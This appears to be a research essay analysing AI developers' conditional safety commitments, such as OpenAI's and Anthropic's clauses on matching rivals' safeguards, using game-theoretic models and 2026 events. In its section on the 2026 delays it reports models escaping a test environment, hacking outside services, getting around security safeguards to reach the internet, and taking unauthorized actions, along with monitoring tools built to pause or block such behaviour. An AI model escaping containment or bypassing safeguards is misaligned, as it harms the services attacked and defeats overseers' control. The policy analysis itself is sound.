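These further reasons explain more of the change than the collective action problem. The October 2024 exception already covered much of that problem, since it allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a reckless rival pulled ahead. But it didn't cover cases where Anthropic could not build a safeguard even if every rival behaved well.

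Critics have focused on the loss of a fixed point at which Anthropic would have to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that the change was understandable, but he worried that without such thresholds danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause less than six months before OpenAI held back a model of its own.

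Anthropic's account of its own influence provides another objection. The company had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

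If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, a promise to pause unilaterally might have been worth more than the collective action argument implies. That argument assumes rivals won't respond to what Anthropic does, and Anthropic's history suggests they do. However, a rival gives up much less by copying a published framework than by copying a long pause, so their earlier copying doesn't show that they would have paused too.

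The new policy has no direct equivalent of the old exception. Anthropic no longer needs one, because it has not promised the stricter safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards can still affect Anthropic's decisions, since it can argue that its own model adds little to the risk that the rival's model already poses.

If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must explain in a published risk report:

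- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how much the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risks others have already created. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to stay more protective than the rival in these circumstances.

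### When Anthropic promises to go higher

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. This is how they stood in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026:

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
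| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to meet or exceed it | Not necessarily |

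A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition also covers a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that is probably due to automated research. Anthropic would look for as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two, with signs of further acceleration.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count, however much they contributed. A model can therefore be very advanced, and dangerous in other ways, without triggering the two commitments to delay.

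Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models. If both competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic must match their protection and delay its own work until it does. If only one can, Anthropic may keep developing and deploying models, even if that competitor's safeguards are excellent, but it must make a significant effort to adopt any of the competitor's measures that are better than its own and affordable.

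A careless competitor can also end the first commitment by catching up. While Anthropic is well ahead, it must delay until it can show that it has contained the risk. That obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, whether or not the competitor that caught up has adequate safeguards. Both promises to delay therefore include a form of downward matching. Anthropic holds itself to the higher standard when no rival is close, or when every close rival meets that standard.

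In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when none of the three situations applied. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In the current version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer.

OpenAI can't use its clause unless it can confirm what a rival has done, so uncertainty leaves its safeguards where they are. Anthropic, however, has no duty to match its competitors' safeguards if it can't tell how strong they are. It warns that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the three situations applies, and will then have to use its judgment.

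### The delays of 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own models had caused trouble. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided task by task which work could resume.

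OpenAI also held back Astra after its August 7 finding about the model's cyber capability. Axios reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the delay to GPT-6 Astra was short. OpenAI had launched the model by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI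 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a recent staff meeting at the company.

OpenAI delayed training again that month. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay affected OpenAI's most powerful models and came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

Anthropic had meanwhile paused some training of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were also working on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

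Anthropic's second delay was for a model it had not yet begun to train. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's next model would start in January instead of November. News reports described this differently, and some readers thought Anthropic had stopped training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage, which describes a delay of at least six weeks to one model. Amodei wrote that the delay's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. The delay did not affect Anthropic's existing products (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

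Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half its lead. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects that included alignment. It will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

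### Did the companies follow each other?

The order of events looks a little like Hay's two gas stations raising their prices in turn. OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic announced a pause in September, OpenAI delayed training later that month, and Anthropic delayed again in November. Both companies had also talked about acting together. Siddiqui writes that at the OpenAI staff meeting, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A few days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman supported slower development and thought it worth the downsides.

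A common cause explains most of this sequence at least as well as matching does. Two gas stations may raise their prices on the same day because crude oil has become more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic had both found their models breaking into systems the models were not supposed to reach, so each had its own reason to improve security. Anthropic had started moving its engineers in April, according to Fortune (2026), three months before the Hugging Face incident.

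The November delay is a better candidate for a response to a rival, since Amodei wrote that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. But he explained it as Anthropic holding itself to a higher standard, and did not cite OpenAI's safeguards or any of the three situations in the appendix.

Individual safeguards have also converged. Fortune describes a new OpenAI system that alerts staff to worrying behavior by a model and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a similar tool that automatically blocks attempts to escape from a test environment. If one company copied the other, this is upward matching, but they may have solved the same problem independently.

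OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November announcement within hours, but offered a proposal instead of a matching delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people, and for safety standards shared by all developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the essay, explains OpenAI's view that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under common rules each would know what its rivals had to do.

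In practice, a rival could respond to Anthropic's six-week delay by speeding up, slowing down or carrying on as planned. Less than a week after the announcement, it was too early to tell which. It may be hard to tell even later, because a company that used those six weeks to catch up would have no reason to announce it.

### How would anyone know that a company had matched downward?

The delays are poor tests of the downward clauses, because in each case the company was strengthening its safeguards. They also don't suggest a pattern, since both companies slowed down, although OpenAI had a downward clause throughout 2026 and Anthropic had given up its own in February.

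Any use of OpenAI's clause should be visible, because the company would have to acknowledge it. Under Anthropic's current rules, a risk report would show if the company had relied on comparisons with competitors. If neither happened for years, the clauses may have discouraged rivals from weakening their safeguards. It could equally mean that no rival had built a dangerous enough model with poor protection, or that OpenAI suspected one had but couldn't confirm it. OpenAI might also have decided that the embarrassment of using the clause outweighed the savings.

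Companies can also weaken a requirement for reasons unrelated to rivals. In May 2025, while its downward clause was in force, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on such people stealing a model. A competitor who saw only the weaker standard could not have told whether Anthropic was responding to another company, had changed its mind about the risk, or wanted to save money.

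## Does matching a rival's safeguards remove the gain from weakening them?

We can't tell from the delays of 2026 whether clauses about rivals deter anyone, but we can use a simple model to work out when they should. The model below is new, and its numbers are invented.

### A model with two developers

Two developers, Larch and Maple, each have half of a market worth 100. Strong safeguards cost each of them 10. If only one developer weakens its safeguards, it takes business worth 20 from the other, because it can release models sooner and its models refuse fewer requests. Each developer with weak safeguards also causes an expected loss of 8 to both, for example through an accident that turns customers or regulators against the whole industry.

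| | Larch earns | Maple earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both have strong safeguards | 40 | 40 |
| Only Maple has weak safeguards | 12 | 62 |
| Only Larch has weak safeguards | 62 | 12 |
| Both have weak safeguards | 34 | 34 |

If Maple weakens its safeguards while Larch's stay strong, it saves 10, wins 20 and loses 8, a gain of 22. If Larch's are already weak, Maple also gains 22 by weakening, since it earns 34 instead of 12. Without matching, both developers therefore weaken their safeguards and earn 34 each, although each would earn 40 if both kept them strong. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in Salop's example of two firms setting prices.

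Now suppose Larch is certain to match at once, and Maple knows it. Maple would still save 10 by weakening its safeguards, but it would win no business from Larch and would lose 16 because two developers would have weak safeguards. It would earn 34 instead of 40, so it keeps its safeguards strong. The pricing argument also applies here, and Maple's loss would be proportionally much larger than the 50 cents Ash lost by cutting its price to $59.

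This result holds only if the developers lose more than they save when both have weak safeguards. If the expected loss were small enough, both would prefer weak safeguards, and matching would not deter either of them.

### Slow, uncertain and incomplete matching

Each of the following changes makes Maple's decision less clear:

| What changes | What Maple earns by weakening | When weakening pays |
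|---|---|---|
| Larch matches after a delay | 62 until Larch matches, then 34 | The delay is more than about 21% of the period |
| Larch might not match | 34 if Larch matches, 62 if it doesn't | The chance of a match is below about 79% |
| Larch's match leaves Maple an advantage | 34 plus the advantage | The advantage is worth more than 6 |

The period is the time over which Maple weighs its gains against its losses. If the period is a year, Larch has about 11 weeks to respond. The calculation assumes that customers who left Larch come back once it matches. If Maple could permanently keep more than 6 of the 20 it had won, it would still gain overall even if Larch matched promptly.

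Smaller imperfections in matching can also combine to make weakening profitable. Suppose Larch has a 90% chance of matching, would take 10% of the period to do so, and would remove only 90% of Maple's advantage. None of these would be enough alone, but together they reduce the effect of matching to about 73% of its full strength (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and Maple would earn about 41.6 by weakening.

Experiments confirm that the speed of the response matters. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. In one version, the students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices almost instantly. After some practice, both cooperated nearly 80% of the time on average. Mutual cooperation fell to about 30% when the minute was split into eight rounds and students saw the other's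 choice only after each round, and to zero when they made a single choice. With one-second rounds, it was nearly as common as in the continuous version.

One of the experiment's four sets of payoffs was almost the same as Larch and Maple's. If the developers' payoffs are rescaled so that the worst outcome earns 0 and mutual strength earns 10, weakening alone earns 17.9 and mutual weakness earns 7.9. Friedman and Oprea used 18 and 8 in the version where they expected cooperation to be hardest. The averages above cover all four versions, so they may overstate cooperation in this one.

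The eight-round games illustrate why the 21% threshold should be applied to the delay as a share of the time remaining, which grows as the end approaches. Each round was only 12.5% of the minute, so a student who defected at the start would have lost by it if the other would otherwise have cooperated throughout. But with payoffs of 18 and 8, a student gains by defecting once fewer than five rounds remain, because there is too little time left for the other's response to cancel the gain. A student who expects the other to defect near the end therefore has a reason to defect sooner. Developers could face the same problem if they believed that the first to reach some level of capability would win for good.

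### How OpenAI's conditions affect the deterrent

Suppose Larch has a clause like OpenAI's, which requires it to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. Larch's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and Maple weakens its own filter until it stops only 50%. If costs, business and risk all change in proportion to the gap between the filters, the outcome depends on how far Larch lowers its own:

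| Larch's filter stops | Maple earns | Expected loss to both developers together |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62 | 16 |
| 80% | 51 | 22 |
| 60% | 40 | 29 |
| 51% | 35 | 32 |

Maple would regret weakening its safeguards only if Larch's filter dropped to stopping about 60% of dangerous requests or fewer. Requiring Larch to stay more protective than its rival therefore limits the harm if the rival weakens its safeguards, but makes the rival more likely to weaken them. A filter that stopped 51% of dangerous requests would satisfy the requirement and deter Maple almost as well as a full match, but the deterrent would become weaker the more seriously Larch took the requirement.

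OpenAI's other main condition, that matching must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, is a bigger obstacle. In the model, a full match doubles the expected loss, so the condition would bar Larch from making one. Maple could see this from the clause, weaken its safeguards, and earn 62.

Now suppose that a second developer with weak safeguards adds no risk, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already use Maple's. Larch could then match, but each developer would lose only 8 and earn 42, more than the 40 it earned with strong safeguards, so the match would not deter Maple. In this version, matching deters Maple only if Maple loses more from its own weak safeguards than the 10 it saves.

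A second unguarded model adds more risk for some dangers than for others. One might be enough for many would-be attackers, though Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to do more with two models than with either alone. The risks of models escaping human control are more likely to add up. In Williams and colleagues' example, if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the chance. OpenAI's clause is therefore least likely to permit matching where matching would hurt a rival most.

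A rival could also avoid triggering the clause by weakening its safeguards gradually. OpenAI can respond only if the rival lacks "comparable" safeguards, whereas a retail guarantee usually applies to any price difference, however small. If Maple weakened its safeguards by a tenth and they still counted as comparable, it would gain 2.2 without triggering a response, and could later try again. Williams and colleagues worry about a similar slow decline, in which each company makes a small change that looks acceptable on its own.

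### What does a clause add?

If Maple weakens its safeguards, Larch earns 12 by keeping its own strong and 34 by weakening them too. Larch would want to match even if it had never said it would, and Maple should expect this. A published matching clause may therefore add little to the threat.

It matters more if Larch would otherwise have promised to keep its safeguards strong whatever its rivals did. Maple could rely on that promise and earn 62. A matching clause takes away this opportunity while still committing Larch to strong safeguards as long as Maple's are strong. (Without that commitment, Larch would be tempted to weaken its safeguards first.)

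A clause can also change a rival's estimate of how likely a match is. If it raised Maple's estimate from 70% to 85%, Maple's expected earnings from weakening its safeguards would fall from 42.4 to 38.2, which is enough to deter Maple. OpenAI's clause might not have this effect, since it only permits OpenAI to match, and only under certain conditions.

Matching also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Larch would still match if they amounted to less than 22, the difference between 12 and 34. Williams and colleagues mention a loss of public trust and a greater risk of being sued. A company that had guarded against a danger and then removed the safeguard would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

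A developer's concern for the public could also make its threat to match less believable. The model includes only the two developers' losses, but a second set of weak safeguards would endanger many other people. If Larch gave that harm a weight of more than 22, it would keep its safeguards strong and accept 12. Maple could then weaken its own without being matched. A developer that cares more about safety is less likely to start a decline in standards but easier to take advantage of.

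### Matching upward

Anthropic's promise to match strong competitors gives a rival a different reason to keep its safeguards strong. Suppose Larch's safeguards start out weak, but it has promised to strengthen them if Maple's are strong:

| What Larch does | Maple earns with strong safeguards | Maple earns with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stays strong whatever Maple does | 40 | 62 |
| Starts strong and matches downward | 40 | 34 |
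| Stays weak whatever Maple does | 12 | 34 |
| Starts weak and matches upward | 40 | 34 |

Downward matching reduces Maple's earnings with weak safeguards from 62 to 34. Upward matching raises its earnings with strong safeguards from 12 to 40. If matching is certain and immediate, Maple faces the same choice under either kind and does better with strong safeguards, earning 40 rather than 34.

The same thresholds apply. Maple would strengthen its safeguards first only if it thought Larch had at least a 79% chance of following, or would follow within the first 21% of the period.

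But a promise to match downward is easier to believe than a promise to match upward. Larch gains by matching downward once Maple has weakened its safeguards. If Maple has strengthened them instead, Larch would lose by matching, because it could earn 62 by leaving its own safeguards weak. Maple therefore has to trust Larch to act against its own immediate interest. Anthropic would likewise have to give up more to keep its promise than OpenAI would to use its permission, so making Anthropic's promise binding would add more than making OpenAI's permission binding.

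The upward promise is also less likely to apply when there are more than two developers, because Anthropic's duty to match its competitors' overall protection applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety. Under such a promise, if a third developer, Oak, had weak safeguards, Larch would not have to match Maple's, however good they were. Suppose Maple has strong safeguards and is one of four competitors covered by Larch's promise. If it thinks each of the other three has an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, it can expect only a 73% chance that the promise will apply.

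This condition protects Larch from having to maintain expensive safeguards while a careless competitor takes its customers. It also lets the least careful developer remove everyone else's reward for being careful. Downward matching has a similar problem, since Larch might weaken its safeguards in response to Oak and take business from Maple, which had done nothing wrong.

### Equal safeguards for every customer

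The closest counterpart in AI to a most-favored-customer clause would be a promise of equal safeguards for every customer.

Such a promise could help where matching is weakest. Suppose a large company offers Maple a contract worth 5 if Maple removes its filters for that company alone. Larch might never find out, so the threat of matching wouldn't stop Maple. If Maple had promised all its customers equal safeguards, it would have to remove the filters for everyone, and Larch would notice and match. Maple would then earn 39 (34 plus 5), so it would turn the contract down. But if the contract were worth 7, Maple would earn 41 and accept. Because of the promise, safeguards would then be weak for both firms' customers instead of for just one company.

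Developers currently apply weaker safeguards to some users than to others, often for good reasons. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, which means giving a capability only to people it trusts not to misuse it. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons exempt some trusted users from its filters. A scientist developing a vaccine may need information that would be dangerous to give to everyone. If all users had the same safeguards, a developer would have to refuse the scientist or remove a protection for everyone.

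A promise to apply the same test to every customer who wants an exemption would be more practical. Maple could then exempt the large company only if it would exempt any other customer that posed as little risk. The promise would be hard to enforce, though, because an AI company's customer may not care that another customer's model has fewer filters, whereas a shopper who hears that someone else paid less has a reason to claim a refund.

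### Promises that depend on other promises

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study a more general version of these arrangements in *A commitment folk theorem*. They treat a price-matching advertisement as a conditional commitment, in which a player decides in advance how its action will depend on another player.

They warn that such commitments can leave the outcome undecided. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to copy each other, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. Larch and Maple could likewise both end up with weak safeguards, and each could correctly say that it had matched the other.

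OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective would prevent this if both developers adopted it. They could not both have weak safeguards under the clause, because each would have to be more protective than the other, so they could both follow it only by keeping their safeguards strong. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar contradiction between two retailers that each promise to undercut the other by $50. However, the requirement weakens the deterrent against a developer that hasn't adopted it.

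Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's action. In their example, a divorcing couple each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Each spouse can do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does, so they can settle cooperatively even though they negotiate only once.

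Larch's equivalent would be to promise strong safeguards to any developer that made the same promise. Maple would earn 40 by making the promise and 34 by refusing. Larch could also respond to a refusal before Maple released anything, so there would be no matching lag. But the promises would have to be binding, and AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks.

The paper's main theorem covers any game with two players and a finite number of choices. It proves that a suitable set of voluntary commitments can support every outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. Larch and Maple can each secure 34 with weak safeguards. Commitments could therefore support strong safeguards, which give each developer 40. They could also support weak safeguards, or a coin toss to decide which developer alone weakens its safeguards, which would give each an average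 of 37. The theorem shows that a good outcome is possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

Because so many outcomes are possible, the players have to agree on one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people usually do this by talking and then signing a binding contract. OpenAI's November 2026 call for shared safety standards could begin such a discussion, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the proposal specifies neither the first capability threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In Kalai and colleagues' retail example, a newspaper or legal body checks that the retailers' advertisements lead to definite prices. A safety agreement would need someone in a similar role.

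Developers would also need to know enough about each other's safeguards. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players who have private information and can make their disclosures conditional too. Larch could agree to reveal how its safeguards work only to developers that did the same. A developer that broke the agreement would lose Larch's cooperation and access to this information.

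### Voluntary agreements with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, directly model a race between two AI developers for a large prize. Safety precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. Before the race, the two can agree to take precautions. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down.

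In the main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Agreements are needed when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, because developers in that range tend to be unsafe even though they would do better as a group by being safe.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the more successful ones. In the lower part of this range, the most successful developers agree to be safe, punish partners who break the agreement, and skip precautions when a competitor refuses to agree. Skipping precautions in response is downward matching, and it prevents a developer from profiting by staying out of the agreement and racing against a safe competitor.

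This supports the idea that conditional safety can keep standards up, but the agreements in the model are much stronger than the current clauses. Both developers know before the race whether they have an agreement, and breaking it carries a penalty. When punishment slows the punisher as much as it slows the offender, some developers agree to be safe and then cheat. OpenAI's clause imposes no penalty on a rival beyond removing the rival's advantage.

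The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as better for society, because the developers gain more on average from speed than they lose in disasters. If a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, safety would be the better choice even at a much lower chance of disaster. A voluntary agreement would not protect those people, since both developers would prefer not to have one.

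## Do AI developers gain from strong safeguards as sellers gain from high prices?

Ash and Birch both earn more whenever their shared price goes up, until it reaches the monopoly price of $60. AI developers may not gain in the same way from shared strong safeguards, because safeguards cost them money and much of the benefit may go to other people. Larch and Maple prefer that both have strong safeguards only if weak ones would do enough damage to the companies themselves.

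In the base case, a developer with weak safeguards caused each developer, itself included, an expected loss of 8. If the loss is only 3 and both developers weaken their safeguards, each saves 10, loses 6 and earns 44, up from 40. Maple then gains by weakening even if Larch matches it at once, so the threat of matching deters neither developer. Matching deters weakening only when the loss is above 5, because two losses of 5 equal the saving of 10.

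| Loss to each developer from one weak developer | Maple earns if both are strong | Maple earns if only Maple is weak | Maple earns if both are weak | Effect of certain, immediate matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 67 | 44 | None, since Maple weakens anyway |
| 8 | 40 | 62 | 34 | Deters Maple |
| 35 | 40 | 35 | −20 | None, since Maple stays strong anyway |

Matching makes a difference only if the loss is between 5 and 30. Above 30, Maple would lose more from its own weak safeguards than it could save and win from Larch, so it would keep them strong even if Larch never responded.

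The public may need strong safeguards at levels of harm far too low for the developers to want them. One developer's safeguards cost 10. If the two developers bore all the harm between them, they would want strong safeguards whenever these were worth their cost, which is once one weak developer caused total harm of 10, or 5 each. If 90% of the harm fell on outsiders, that total would have to reach 100 before the developers preferred strong safeguards.

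### What makes developers bear more of the harm?

Courts could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose the loss is 3, and a developer with weak safeguards also expects to pay damages of 5. Maple would still gain 22 if only it weakened its safeguards, so damages alone wouldn't deter it. But once Larch had matched, Maple would earn 39, less than the 40 it started with. Even a modest liability can therefore make matching a deterrent again.

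Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that ended civilization. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't tell in advance whether a failure will be small enough for someone to hold them responsible.

Customers also punish some failures. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, argue that few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should produce considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, but that leading AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. Business customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay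 for a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon.

An accident could also damage the reputation of the whole industry. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) suggest that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls development and makes being first less valuable. But Tan expects smaller disasters to have little effect, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

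Regulators can fine developers with weak safeguards, or set a minimum that makes matching less important. Companies may welcome this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a company that adapts it for a particular use. Suitable standards for both can benefit both, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other will too. But a weak standard for the second company alone can make the product less safe, because the developer does less and relies on its partner to do the rest. These companies are partners, not rivals, so the model supports only the general point that a binding rule can help the companies it restricts.

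### Catastrophes that spare no one

Tan explains why developers might not be especially careful about a catastrophe, even one that would ruin them along with everyone else. In his model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it.

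Suppose deployment costs 10, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 60 to whoever deploys it first. If it is not, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The first player to deploy expects to lose 30 (a gain of 30, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment). A player that waits while the other deploys expects to lose 50. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects to lose.

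Making the catastrophe worse doesn't make waiting the better choice. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected loss would be 480 from going first and 500 from waiting. Going first would still be better by 20, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way.

This result depends on the other player deploying if the first one waits. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a player would avoid the loss altogether. The risk of a shared catastrophe can therefore give developers a strong common interest in safety without making any of them act on it. They also need a reason to think their own restraint will affect what the others do, and a believable promise to match could provide one.

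Tan considers two other remedies. One makes the player that deploys an unsafe system liable for both players' losses. The other shares the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits. In the example, Tan's formulas imply that if the loser received more than a third of the prize, each player would rather wait than go first, however severe the catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may already prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first isn't worth much more than being second.

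### The prize for being first

Abraham and colleagues, writing for RAND, are more hopeful than Tan about shared catastrophes. They model two countries that each choose a baseline path to AGI or a faster one that neglects risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. If either chooses the faster path, both suffer a shared harm, which is no greater if both choose it.

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of winning. If the shared cost is 10, the countries can expect the following:

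| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on the baseline path | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first accelerates | 66 | 34 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and matching would solve it if it were certain and immediate. If the shared cost were above 16, neither country would want to accelerate unless it expected the other to. Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan considers players already in one.

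Both countries in the RAND model always prefer mutual restraint, however small the shared cost, just as sellers always prefer a shared high price. They do so because restraint is free in the model. Accelerating changes who is likely to win, but it saves no money, and reaching the prize sooner doesn't make it more valuable. When safeguards cost something, as they do for Larch and Maple, the two sides may not both prefer mutual restraint.

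*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but slows development. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, such a firm reasons that a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

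In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It may also increase the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. The model also suggests that a firm can benefit from convincingly committing to move cautiously, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. The firms would then be matching upward without having promised to.

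Jensen and colleagues study a contest in which each player buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A player's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner takes the whole prize unless there is a disaster, which costs every player. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of assumptions, and found four patterns:

- Between identical players, more expensive computing power improves safety only if safety would decline when players spent proportionally more on both safety and performance.
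- A large enough subsidy to one player can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because that player no longer has to worry about its rivals.
- If players differ in how efficiently they improve performance, it is often safer to subsidize the more efficient one.
- If one player believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidizing that player is typically safer. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can reduce safety.

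These results suggest another difference from retail. Price matching works best between similar sellers, but in this contest closely matched players are often the most tempted to cut corners on safety, while a player with a comfortable lead has room to be careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much developers might gain from holding back together. In its scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms top human experts. Without a common rule, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. A common rule chosen purely to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce that chance to 6%.

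Gan leaves out losses to people outside the companies, so on these assumptions self-interest alone would make the companies strongly prefer restraint. But the 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk were 25%, the common rule would still reduce it to about 4%. If it were below about 12%, the model couldn't explain why companies would race as fast as Gan assumes. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, so we can learn little from the model about developers who share that view.

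If one company alone adopted the slow pace, the risk would fall by only 27% as much as under the common rule. Its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, but only from 50% to 35%. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

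### Can matching take away a lasting lead?

A store that loses customers to a competitor's price cut can win them back by matching it. Suppose an AI developer, Maple, weakens its safeguards to finish its next model sooner, and a rival developer, Larch, later does the same. They now develop at the same speed, but Maple keeps the lead it gained before Larch followed.

If each weak developer causes a loss of 8, Maple gains overall if it can keep an advantage worth more than 6. If the loss were 16, both developers would earn 18 with weak safeguards. Even if Maple kept all 20 of the business it had won, it would earn 38, less than the 40 it earned before. A lasting lead therefore makes matching a weaker deterrent, but matching can still work if weak safeguards would hurt the developers enough.

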